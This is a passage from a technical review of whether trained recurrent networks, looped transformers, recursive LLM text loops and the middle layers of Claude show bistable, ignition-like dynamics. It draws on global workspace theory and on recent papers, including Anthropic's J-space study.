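A network can have an attractor that is not a fixed point. With w = −1.5, the unit alternates between +0.86 and −0.86 forever, but the search finds only the unstable point at 0. Trained networks can also have such attractors. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network trained on voltage recordings from a cortical neuron. The network is bistable because, under the same conditions, it has both a stable fixed point and a stable cycle that corresponds to spiking.

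The result also depends on the input that the researchers hold constant. The one-population network with w = 0.6 has two stable states only when it receives some input, so a search at zero input would find only one. Sussillo and Barak left out the input for tasks with brief pulses but included it for a network that had to produce sine waves, because that network's fixed points existed only under the matching input. The search usually starts from states the network visited during its task, so it can miss attractors far from those states.

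A slow point can also be mistaken for a fixed point. At w = 1.5 and I = 0.22, the low state has just disappeared, but near h = −0.59 the unit moves by only 0.008 per update. A unit that starts at −0.86 takes about 32 updates to rise past zero, so in a task of 20 steps it would seem to have a second stable state. Sussillo and Barak call such a remnant a ghost. They point out that a ghost may be enough for a task, since few tasks require unlimited memory, and that noise can make a ghost indistinguishable from a fixed point. This matters for ignition because a state that has to last only a few hundred milliseconds could be a ghost.

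### Tasks that require memory or a choice

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three binary values. Each of three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse while ignoring the other two inputs. They searched for fixed points from 600 starting states and found 26. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of remembered values. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two were saddles with four.

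To see what the saddles do, they varied the size of a pulse that should flip one value from 0 to 1. Larger pulses brought the network closer to a saddle before it returned to its original attractor, until a large enough pulse sent it to the other attractor. This network has the same kind of threshold that Klatzmann and colleagues found in their reduced cortical circuit, though nobody designed it to have one.

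The closest trained counterpart to ignition is the detection network in *Neural dynamics of perceptual detection under temporal uncertainty* (Carnevale, Barak and colleagues, 2014). Monkeys had to report whether they had felt a vibration, which could come at any moment within an uncued window. The researchers trained a network on the same task, using only the correct answers as the training signal. The analysis again found a saddle on the boundary between two attractors. The network had also learned when the vibration could come. During the window its state moved closer to the boundary, so a weaker vibration was enough for a "yes". In the 2005 workspace simulation the starting state mattered too, but it depended on vigilance and chance instead of learned timing.

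Training the network to give a yes-or-no answer may have produced the two attractors. The network therefore cannot show whether detection would split into two outcomes if no report were required.

In *Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* (2025), networks learned a memory task in which they compared two cues separated by a delay. After the first cue, the network settled at one of two fixed points, and the second cue moved it to one of four.

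### A line of states instead of two

When a task requires a quantity instead of a category, training tends to produce line attractor dynamics. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of recurrent network on three collections of reviews to judge whether a review was positive or negative. Each network read the text one token (roughly a word) at a time.

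In each kind of network, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points, with q below 10⁻⁸, lying along a curve. The curve was a line attractor: disturbances away from it died out quickly, while those along it hardly faded because one eigenvalue was very close to 1. Words like "amazing" pushed the state toward one end and words like "horrible" toward the other, while neutral words barely moved it. For networks trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest disturbance had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens. An average review had 175 words, so by the end the network would keep about 84 percent of the first word's effect.

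This is an evidence accumulator with almost no leak and no bound. Its activity outlasts the input, but the level depends on how much evidence has come in, so there is no all-or-none step. The result seems to be general. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) later started the search from 10,000 states and again found a line. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the attractors for texts with N categories form a shape with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three categories.

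These lines are approximate. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) notes that small changes to a network can destroy a continuum of fixed points. Sussillo and Barak had already found an imperfect continuum in a network that averaged the last two pulses it received. The network stored the two values on a surface made almost entirely of slow points, with only two true fixed points. Over 1,000 seconds without input, its state drifted along the surface, but a trial lasted only about 30 seconds, so the drift had little effect.

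### Cells designed to be bistable

Training often fails when a network has to remember something for hundreds of steps. The standard remedy is a gated cell, such as the long short-term memory (LSTM) or the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which learns how much of its old state to keep at each step. Vecoven and colleagues changed the GRU so that each cell could become bistable by itself. In their bistable recurrent cell (BRC), the update is

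h → c·h + (1 − c)·tanh(Ux + a·h)

Here U weights the input, c sets how slowly the cell changes, and a is the strength of its feedback to itself. Both a and c vary from step to step. Because a can take any value between 0 and 2, a cell can switch between one stable state and two. The corresponding gate in a GRU stays between 0 and 1. In a variant, the nBRC, the other cells in the layer also influence a and c.

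To test the cells, the researchers showed networks a sequence of random numbers and, at the end, asked them to output the first one. Guessing gives an average squared error of about 1.

| Sequence length | BRC | nBRC | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 600 | 0.16 | 0.0005 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

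The standard cells were slightly better on short sequences but useless on long ones. In another test, networks read images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel. The GRU classified 98.8 percent correctly, slightly more than the BRC. When 300 black pixels followed each image, the GRU dropped to 10.8 percent, about chance, while the BRC reached 97.6 percent. In a separate memory task, the share of bistable cells in the middle layers rose whenever the network received a number it had to store, so the network used bistability.

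The GRU's failure on long sequences came largely from how it was trained. Training it on sequences in which the number to remember could appear at any point, so that some delays were short, reduced its error on the 600-step test to about 0.04. The cell could represent a long memory, but it did not learn to when trained on long delays alone.

Bistable cells are not a model of ignition, because ignition requires a feedback loop that runs through a large part of the network. Each BRC feeds back only to itself, so one can switch states without recruiting any other.

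### What training does to the number of stable states

Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021), in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, tracked stable states during training. They let states that the network had visited evolve under the same constant input, typically for 2,000 updates, and counted the distinct end points. Most standard networks started with a single stable state. On tasks with long delays, errors began to fall only when several appeared. However, this test can count slowly converging states as separate attractors. On a line attractor with a time constant of 1,000 updates, for example, 14 percent of the difference between two states would remain after 2,000 updates, so they would be counted as two attractors.

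The researchers then added a warmup before training, which adjusted the networks to have as many stable states as possible. With it, standard cells learned to recall the first number of a sequence with an error below 0.001, compared with more than 0.5 without it. The warmup didn't help networks recognise digits from scrambled pixels, and it made the LSTM and GRU worse. That task seems to depend on graded, fading traces, which a network loses when its state quickly settles into one of a few attractors.

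Training on a single task can produce either kind of network. Bakija, De Geeter and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Multistability for Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to walk down a corridor and turn in the direction signalled at the entrance. With corridors of one to three steps, all 90 networks learned the task. The article reports that 57 of them were bistable, although its breakdown by cell type adds up to 73. The others had a single stable state, which is enough to retain the signal for up to three steps.

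The difference appeared in a corridor of 100 steps, where most of the bistable networks still turned correctly and none of the others solved the task. Training directly in the long corridor produced fewer bistable networks, 36 of 90, partly because learning there was unstable. Some of the networks trained this way had only one stable state and solved the task with a slowly fading trace, but they failed in an even longer corridor. So a need for longer memory does not by itself make training more likely to find attractors.

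Most of this work on bistable cells comes from one group at the University of Liège and uses tasks chosen because they need lasting memory. Other studies also report varied solutions. In *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019), networks learned to give a high output only after pulses on both of two inputs. One network settled at a stable fixed point in every case, while another oscillated whenever only one pulse had arrived. Brownell (2026), in *Learning Discrete Successor Transitions in Continuous Attractor Networks*, trained networks to step from one stable state to the next. When stability was checked only briefly, the networks reached high accuracy without lasting attractors. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a decision task on which networks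 usually develop line attractors, and a way to steer training toward solutions without them.

According to *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), the layout of fixed points varied much less between networks trained on the same task than the networks' activity patterns did. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) likewise attributes varied behaviour to a few mechanisms, and concludes that the range of solutions is "above all else, a property of the task itself". A task thus limits the possible solutions but often leaves more than one, and the details of training determine which one a network learns.

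### Recurrence that rules out two states

Some recurrent networks cannot become bistable, however they are trained. State-space models, a recent alternative to transformers for long sequences, update their state linearly (h → Ah + Bx), which makes training fast because computers can process all the steps of a sequence in parallel. But for any constant input, a stable linear update has exactly one steady state, like the near-critical loop without an S-curve. Bakija and colleagues show that the same is true of gated networks whose gates depend only on the input.

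De Geeter, Lambrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelizable memory recurrent units*, get around this by writing hysteresis into the update. Their unit's value is either +α or −α. If the input's magnitude is at least β, the unit takes the value with the input's sign, and otherwise it keeps its old value. The unit can hold one bit indefinitely, but it has no gradual dynamics. Brandoit, Fyon and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Improving the Performance and Learning Stability of Parallelizable RNNs* that it performs worse than other parallel networks on complex sequences.

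In a harder version of the corridor task, an agent saw a table of directions once, at the start, and then received a clue at each corridor about which entry to use. Networks with fading memory were more accurate than networks of bistable units for up to 100 corridors but fell to chance by 10,000. The bistable networks stayed above chance throughout. Hybrid networks with half of each type of unit outperformed both over long sequences, and some still chose almost perfectly after 10,000 corridors.

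## Transformers run in a loop

Trained recurrent networks carry a hidden state from one step to the next. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, turns each token into a list of numbers, which each layer changes and passes to the next. Within a single forward pass, activity never returns to a layer it has left, so there is no recurrent excitation.

Two kinds of loop are common in transformers. In a looped transformer, the hidden state goes through the same layers repeatedly before the model gives its output. Because this state is a list of numbers, researchers can look for fixed points as they do in other recurrent networks. In the second kind, a program feeds the model's text back to it as its next input, as happens whenever a chatbot writes a reply longer than one token. Researchers need another definition of a stable state for this loop.

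### One fixed state per layer

Looping lets a model do more computation on a problem without more parameters. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, examined four such models: Huginn, Ouro, Parcae and a version of Llama to which other researchers had added a loop. The models' repeated blocks have 4 to 24 layers. Blayney and colleagues ran each model on 256 mathematical word problems for 128 repetitions and measured how far each layer's output was from its value at the final repetition. The distance shrank quickly in three models, but Ouro's state kept drifting.

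When the state settles, it settles at a different value after each layer. Suppose a block has two layers, and the state is a single number. The first layer halves the number and adds 1, and the second halves it and adds 4. If 6 enters the block, the first layer turns it into 4 and the second turns it back into 6. Each layer then gives the same output on every pass, while the state alternates between 4 and 6. Blayney and colleagues prove that whenever a whole block reaches a fixed point, every layer within it does too. The states along the cycle are therefore one fixed point seen at different layers, not rival attractors. In the example, any starting number leads to the same cycle, because each pass through the block divides the number's distance from 6 by four.

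For about 0.02 percent of tokens, Huginn's state circled or kept drifting instead of settling. A long introductory prompt raised the share to 0.14 percent. These figures depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by eye.

The three models that converged receive the original input again at every repetition, but Ouro does not. Blayney and colleagues tested the effect of this repeated input in untrained 12-layer models. None was stable without it, and most designs were stable with it. They also trained small versions of Parcae in which one number set how much of the old state carried over to the next repetition. When that number was 0.25, predictions stayed steady well beyond the 16 repetitions used in training. When it was 1.0, the state kept growing and predictions got worse.

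Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, explains that without repeated input, the input sets only the starting state. For almost all parameter values, the fixed points of such a loop are isolated, so the input can only select a basin of attraction. With repeated input, the fixed point itself can shift gradually as the input changes. Labovich considers basin selection a weakness, partly because small differences in the input fade exponentially and leave little signal for training. Small looped transformers without repeated input also failed completely at computing running totals when the sequences grew from 32 to 512 bits.

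In bistable models of ignition, however, a brief stimulus selects the basin. Repeated input resembles a stimulus that never ends, so a looped language model that receives it can't show persistence in normal use.

### Solving for the fixed point

If the loop ends at a fixed point anyway, a model can solve for that point directly. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, built language models that do this and named them Attractor Models. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, first proposes an output y₀. A smaller module T then looks for a state y* that satisfies

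y* = T(y*, y₀)

The solver combines several earlier estimates to converge in fewer steps than plain repetition, and it stops when another step would hardly change the result. The model is trained on ordinary next-token prediction.

An Attractor Model with 770 million parameters scored higher on a set of benchmarks (26.8 against 25.5) than a standard transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on twice as much data, although the larger model was slightly better at predicting held-out text. In smaller test models, 99.7 percent of tokens reached a fixed point when the module received y₀ at every step, compared with 12.4 percent when y₀ was only the starting state.

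Despite their name, these models show little that resembles ignition. During training, the backbone's proposal moved so close to the fixed point that the state barely has to move to reach it, and Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad could remove the solver afterwards with little loss.

### Why contraction leaves only one state

The theory behind these models relies on contraction. An update F is a contraction if it brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor L, which is below 1:

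|F(a) − F(b)| ≤ L × |a − b|

A contraction can't have two different fixed points, because the update would leave both where they are, and a contraction must shrink the distance between any two different states. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, a fixed point exists and the state converges to it from any start. With L = 0.9, 50 updates reduce any initial difference between two states to at most about 0.5 percent of its size.

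Therefore, a looped transformer whose update is a contraction for every input has exactly one fixed point per input and cannot be bistable. Without noise, repeated runs on the same input converge to the same state. After the input changes, the old state fades at a rate set by L, so there is no hysteresis. The average response curve can still be steep. For example, the single tanh unit with w = 0.9 is a contraction, but near zero its steady state changes ten times as much as its input.

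A trained transformer may not be a contraction. *Energy-Entropy Regularization* (Lam, 2026) derives a condition under which a loop with one attention head has a unique fixed point. For each token, attention computes a weighted average of information from the others. The condition becomes harder to meet as the weights concentrate on fewer tokens. It requires a sum to stay below 2 when the output weights are the largest that the theorem allows. In the simplest version, one term of that sum is 1 when attention is spread evenly, but with 16 tokens it rises to 4 when each token attends to only one. A loop that fails the condition may have a second stable state, but failing does not prove that it does.

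Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad assume contraction only in a region around the fixed point, and they acknowledge that a trained block may not meet even this condition. In their experiments, small disturbances at the fixed point generally shrank. This shows that the point is an attractor, but there could be others. For example, the tanh unit with w = 1.5 shrinks disturbances at both of its stable states, and it has two because the update stretches differences near zero.

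Blayney and colleagues compare each run with its own last state, so their measurements also cannot rule out a second attractor that the run never reached. A direct test would give a model the same input with different starting states and check whether the runs end in the same state.

### A looped transformer with two stable answers

Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained looped transformers on a task that rewards bistability. Each network had one repeated block and a hidden state of 16 numbers. It received a single token carrying the evidence, a positive or negative number h, and had to report the sign. In 20 to 80 percent of trials, depending on the network, Kim withdrew the evidence partway through, so the network had to hold its answer without it. Training also penalised hidden states that kept changing. All 15 networks, three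 random initialisations at each of five withdrawal rates, answered every held-out trial correctly.

Kim then followed the fixed point for one answer while increasing the evidence against it. A network is in the fold phase if this fixed point meets a saddle at some strength of evidence and both disappear. The low state of the one-population equation disappears in the same way when the input reaches 0.18. Kim also found other outcomes, and the last column of the table gives the count for ten networks with the same task settings but different random initialisations.

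| Phase | Effect of growing evidence against the current answer | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | The fixed point meets a saddle and disappears | 5 |
| Neimark–Sacker | The fixed point remains but becomes unstable, and the state circles around it | 1 |
| Rigid | The fixed point stays stable at every strength tested | 1 |
| Monostable | There is no second stable state to follow | 3 |

All ten networks were equally accurate, so we cannot tell from accuracy whether a network is bistable. The three monostable networks presumably held their answer in a slowly fading trace, as some of the recurrent networks trained on short corridors did. Random initialisation mattered much more than how often the evidence disappeared. In eight of the ten networks, the phase was settled after 250 training steps, although the training error later fell much further.

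To check that the fold was real, Kim compared it with the simplest equation that has one. Let ε be the amount by which the evidence exceeds the fold value, and u the state's position along the direction in which it moves most slowly. Close to the fold, one repetition changes u as follows:

u → u + gε + bu²

Kim calculated the positive constants g and b from the trained network. When ε is negative, there are two fixed points, an attractor and a saddle. When ε is positive, there are none, but the state moves by only gε per repetition where u is near zero. Escaping from there takes about (π/2)/√(gbε) repetitions, so quartering ε doubles the escape time. The same bottleneck delayed the tanh unit for 32 updates just after its low state had disappeared.

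At an equal distance below the fold, each repetition removes a fraction 2√(gb|ε|) of any small disturbance. Multiplying this fraction by the escape time gives π, whatever the values of g and b. Kim measured an average product of 3.146 in seven networks with a fold, with a standard deviation of 0.017. The agreement is strong evidence that training produced a fold, since nothing in the comparison was fitted.

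The slow escape also means that a switch with two definite outcomes can be slow. When Kim spread the strength of the evidence evenly above the fold, the share of unfinished trials fell as the inverse square of the time allowed. The formula predicts that 1 percent of trials remain unfinished after ten times as long as the easiest trial needed, and the measured shares were 0.7 to 1.1 percent.

The fold phase implies hysteresis, since both answers are stable when the evidence is zero. In the seven networks, evidence against the current answer had to exceed a threshold between 0.021 and 0.215 to remove it, and switching back would require evidence of the opposite sign. In the one Neimark–Sacker network that Kim analysed, the fixed point became unstable at 0.0386, but the state only left the neighbourhood of the old answer at about 0.050. Between those values the state kept circling, with about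 42 repetitions per turn, so a lasting state in a looped transformer can be a cycling one.

These networks are tiny, and their task requires two answers that persist without input, so they show that a looped transformer can be bistable but not that language models are. They also have no resting state. They switch between two answers, as the Wong-Wang circuit does after a stimulus has forced a choice, whereas ignition is a switch from low to high activity. Kim proposes looking for the same distribution of solution times in large looped models.

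The results weaken one argument against bistability in those models. Blayney and colleagues calculated how strongly the linear part of the update preserves the old state and found values of 0.24 to 0.52 in four trained models, well below the limit of 1. In Kim's networks this value was 0.90, also below 1, and most of them still had two stable states. The nonlinear part of the update can create a second attractor even when the linear part alone would make any state fade.

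### Loops through text

In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) studied what happens when a language model repeatedly receives its own output. The study used GPT-4o mini, with a partial replication on another small OpenAI model. In the main experiment, the model continued a text for 30 steps, and each new passage was added to the end of the transcript. At step 15, Kaplanski inserted a passage of 5 to 400 tokens from a different run of the same kind.

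To compare the runs, Kaplanski converted the last 4,000 characters of each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content, and grouped these lists into 12 clusters. A pattern counts as "attractor-like" if it meets at least three of four criteria: the final cluster is predictable, the run stays in or returns to a region more than expected by chance, the result holds when the text is converted to numbers in a different way, and the run contracts, cycles or collapses. Kaplanski calls this a working definition, not proof of attractors in the strict sense.

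Language models choose words partly at random, so runs diverge without any intervention. Two undisturbed runs from the same starting text ended in different clusters 35 percent of the time. In the table, a run "jumps and stays" if it changes cluster at the insertion and is still in the new one at the end.

| Inserted tokens | Ends in a different cluster from an undisturbed run | Jumps and stays |
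|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 4% |
| 80 | 58% | 4% |
| 200 | 62% | 13% |
| 400 | 67% | 16% |

A passage of about 40 tokens was enough for half the runs to end in a different cluster from their controls, but random divergence accounts for much of that. The largest effect was 32 percentage points above the 35 percent baseline. The 40-token estimate is also rough, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 242 tokens. Unrelated text had no visible effect at any length, so the content of the passage matters as well as its length. However, as few as 5 tokens of unrelated text moved 62 percent of loops written as a dialogue, and that share did not rise steadily with longer passages.

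Most changes of cluster did not last. Of 200 runs that received 400 tokens, 69 changed cluster at once. By the end, 32 of these were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to the old one and 24 had moved elsewhere. By these counts, 28 percent of all runs changed cluster at once and ended outside their original cluster, although Kaplanski reports about 36 percent.

In these runs, the model received only the last 12,000 characters of the transcript. More changes lasted when it received the whole transcript. About half the runs jumped and ended outside their original cluster after 400 inserted tokens, and 75 to 80 percent did so after 1,500. Fewer ended in the cluster they had first jumped to (51 percent at 1,500 tokens, 32 percent at 2,000 and 41 percent at 3,000). The dip at 2,000 mostly disappeared when Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps, so it was probably caused by the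 timing of the measurement.

### How close this comes to a test of persistence

When the model receives the whole transcript, the inserted passage stays in the input at every later step. A lasting change in these runs is therefore a response to continuing input and does not count as persistence.

The runs with limited memory seem closer to a real test. Kaplanski attributes their low persistence to the limit removing the inserted passage within 10 to 15 steps, but the study's own figures do not support this. Each step adds about 600 characters, so the 12,000-character limit covers about 20 steps. The limit removes the oldest text first, so a 400-token passage inserted at step 15 would still be there at step 29, the last one. It is therefore unclear why the two memory settings gave different results.

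Loops in which each output replaces the previous text come closer to testing a brief stimulus. If the inserted passage becomes the new text, nearly every run switches, but this follows from the replacement rule and reveals little about the model. Kaplanski therefore also ran a version in which the passage was in the input for only one step and the model's reply became the next text. Between 12 and 32 percent of these runs ended in a different cluster from their controls. This does not exceed the 35 percent divergence among undisturbed runs of the continuing kind, so there is little sign that a brief input had a lasting effect.

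The clusters also limit what the experiment can show about all-or-none behaviour. Every run must belong to one of 12 clusters, so even a gradual change in the text counts as a sudden switch once it crosses a border. Counting switches therefore cannot show whether the texts themselves fall into separate groups. Ignition is a change in activity, but the study measures only the content of the text, not the activity inside the model.

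The experiment also does not test for hysteresis. It inserts different amounts of text into separate runs, always in the same direction, and never measures how much text would bring a redirected run back. Even that measurement would be hard to interpret, because the loop's growing transcript stores the run's history whether or not the model has two stable states. A fairer test would keep the amount of text constant, slowly raise and then lower the share that favours one pattern, and delete all but the model's latest reply at each step. If the switch still happened at different shares on the way up and on the way down, the history would have to be in the latest reply, since the earlier ones were deleted.

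## Abrupt transitions across the layers of language models

An ordinary language model has no recurrent excitation within a forward pass, but two studies from 2026 looked for ignition there, using layer depth as a stand-in for time. In masking experiments, early brain responses grow roughly in proportion to the stimulus and late ones jump. This suggests that ignition in a language model would appear as a gradual response in early layers and an abrupt switch in later ones.

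### Reading activity as words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They measured 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so "layer 38" is 38 percent of the way through the model.

At each token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix U converts this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the next token. The Jacobian lens translates the activity of earlier layers into words too. Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream at one layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream, both at the same position and at later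 ones. For tiny changes a matrix describes the effect. This matrix is a Jacobian, like the one used to test fixed points in recurrent networks, but it covers all the remaining layers and not a single update. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 text samples:

J = average of ∂(final residual stream at position t′) / ∂(residual stream at this layer, position t), for all t′ ≥ t

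Each row of the product UJ belongs to one token and is called its lens vector. Activity along that vector makes the model more likely, averaged over many contexts, to produce the token now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. The lens converts the activity at one position into a ranked list of tokens.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

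The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a sum of enough lens vectors could represent almost any activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of states that a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, can produce when added with positive weights. The J-space part of the activity never accounts for more than 10 percent of its variance, but the model's reports depend heavily on it. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split each concept's representation into its J-space part, which accounted for a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts put the swapped-in concept among the model's five most likely answers on 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the rest.

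Much of Claude's processing doesn't use the J-space. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude processed a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but continued the passage in Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space content reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning to near zero but barely affected multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens produces mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, it shows abstract words that persist from one token to the next, and in the last few layers it shows the token the model is about to produce. If anything like ignition happens in a forward pass, layer 38 is the natural place to look for it.

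### A blend of two countries

To find out whether the transition is all-or-none, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model ambiguous words. A token's embedding is its list of numbers before any layer has changed it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of the embeddings of two countries, A and B:

input = (1 − α) × B + α × A

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, for 640 combinations. In each, they raised α from 0 to 1 and recorded the activity at the blended word in every measured layer. They calculated how far the activity had moved from its value for pure B toward its value for pure A, as a fraction of the full distance. This fraction is 0 at α = 0 and 1 at α = 1 by construction, so only its values in between are informative. The measure does not use the lens.

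In the early layers, the share followed the blend roughly in proportion. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 or near 1 and switched sharply between them at some value of α. The researchers measured sharpness as the change in α needed to take the share from 10 to 90 percent. This transition width would be 0.8 if activity copied the blend. The width was large in early layers and fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42. The J-space part of the activity had a slightly narrower transition than the rest and reached its minimum width earlier. The researchers measured only 25 layers, about six of which span the fall, so the experiment cannot show whether the sharpening happens mostly in one layer or across several.

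The lens results were similar. In the first layers, neither country ranked highly. A few layers later, one of the two appeared in the list for nearly pure inputs but not for even blends. By layer 38, one appeared even for the most ambiguous blends.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for two-peaked responses. For each pair of countries, they chose the α at which the response was most ambiguous on average and compared the sentences at that α. In early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the model, most J-space shares were near 0 or 1, while many of the shares for the remaining activity were still near 0.5. Deeper in the workspace layers, both sets of shares had two peaks, and the J-space peaks were clearer.

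### A choice between contents, not a detection

These results show a steep response curve, which is the first mark of all-or-none behaviour. They come closer to the brain experiments than measuring only how activity changes with depth, because the researchers varied the input and examined the response layer by layer. But the input was never weak, since the model received a country at every α and the experiment varied which one. The Wong-Wang circuit makes this kind of choice when both of its groups receive a stimulus and one must win. A detection experiment also needs some inputs that go undetected, but here one country reached the J-space even when the input was most ambiguous.

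The two peaks also arise differently from those in brain recordings. Sergent and colleagues found two peaks when people heard the same faint vowel repeatedly. A forward pass has no noise apart from tiny numerical effects, so identical inputs produce identical responses. The randomness in a chatbot's replies comes from choosing among the scored tokens after the pass. The peaks in Claude therefore come from differences between sentences, each of which can tip the model toward one country. A steep curve whose threshold varies between sentences is enough to explain them. If the switch takes up 0.05 of the range of α and its position varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 80 percent of sentences would have a share below 10 or above 90 percent at the average switching point.

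Feedforward layers can easily produce such a curve. For example, each layer in a row of identical layers could replace the share x with 3x² − 2x³. This function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and pushes every other value between 0 and 1 away from 0.5. A share of 0.45 becomes 0.43 after one layer, 0.17 after five and less than 0.001 after eight, while 0.55 ends above 0.999. If a network applied the same function in a loop, 0 and 1 would be attractors. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a feedforward network can reproduce a recurrent one for as many steps as it has layers. However, a recurrent network can hold its state after the input has gone, whereas a feedforward network stops at its last layer.

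The sharpening may also have little to do with entry into a workspace. During training the model receives only whole tokens, never blends, so its early layers may have learned to treat any input as the nearest familiar word. The J-space would then reflect the result, as would the rest of the model's activity. Activity outside the J-space did switch as well, a little later and less sharply. Janiak and colleagues, whom Gurnee and colleagues cite, also found stable regions with sharp boundaries in the middle layers when they moved gradually from one input to another.

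GNW theory also requires the winning content to be amplified and broadcast, and the evidence for this is better. Within the workspace layers, the next block of neurons responded up to about ten times as strongly to lens vectors as to random directions of the same size. Before layer 38, the ratio was close to 1. A small group of attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, also copied J-space content unusually faithfully. In another experiment, the researchers inserted a concept into the model's activity and asked the model what it had detected. It named the concept on 54 percent of trials, but on only 9 percent after they disabled the top 1 percent of these heads. The tenfold ratio is not evidence of self-excitation, because it measures the size of the neurons' response, which need not strengthen the concept that caused it.

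Hysteresis cannot occur within a single pass over a fixed text, because the activity depends only on that text and not on the inputs the experimenter tried before it. But it could occur across tokens. If one text contained a series of blends that moved from France to China and back, attention to the earlier blends might delay the switch in both directions. The text would still be storing the history, as it does in loops that feed a model its own output.

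### What Dehaene and Naccache grant and what they miss

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, among them two of the authors of GNW theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They accept that it has several properties of a workspace:

- The model can report its contents, which is how the researchers found it.
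- It holds a small selection of what the model represents.
- Many parts of the network read from it and write to it.
- One representation can serve many tasks, such as finding a country's capital and its currency.
- Deliberate reasoning depends on it, and routine processing largely does not.

They conclude that the J-space meets their criterion of global availability. They also see preliminary signs of self-monitoring, the second property they require of a conscious machine. For example, when Claude received fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fraud" that did not appear in its reply.

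They conclude that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". The intensity of a content may vary, they write, but its presence should be all-or-nothing and depend on whether another content already occupies the workspace. They propose showing a picture at increasing contrast to a model that accepts images. Activity in early layers should rise steadily, while the J-space should switch on at a threshold. They would then repeat a stimulus exactly at the threshold to see whether responses split into two groups, and ask the model to hold two contents at once to see whether the two interfere.

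The commentary grew out of several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the Anthropic project, and Gurnee and colleagues responded to it with new analyses. These included the blended-countries experiment, which Dehaene and Naccache describe in a later note as showing a quick transition to an all-or-none representation. They did not withdraw their verdict, and the experiment only partly meets their proposal because it varied the mixture of two contents at constant strength and compared different sentences. The contrast experiment has still not been done. Gurnee and colleagues observe some competition for the J-space but say it is unclear whether this resembles the sharp competition of ignition in the brain. The repeated-threshold test would need a change of design, such as adding noise to the activity, because otherwise every repetition would give the same result.

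The evidence on competition is mixed. In one analysis, Claude copied a sentence while holding in mind either two concepts or a concept and an arithmetic problem. The two concepts appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict (46 percent, against 53 percent in a control), but a concept and the answer to the problem rarely did (9 percent, against 29 percent). The answer reached the top five words in 95 percent of trials without the concept and 72 percent with it. In the 2005 workspace simulation, by contrast, any active content blocked its rival.

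Gurnee and colleagues had estimated that about 25 lens vectors are active at once, far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that many of these vectors were facets of one idea, and later analyses support this. When Claude read a list of 80 unrelated words, about six of the words it had read so far were present at any moment across all the workspace layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When the list contained only animals, nearly all 80 words were present once the model had read the first few, including words it had yet to read. A single colour word after eight animals displaced most of them. This replacement is abrupt, but it follows a change in the input and doesn't show that the old content resisted the new.

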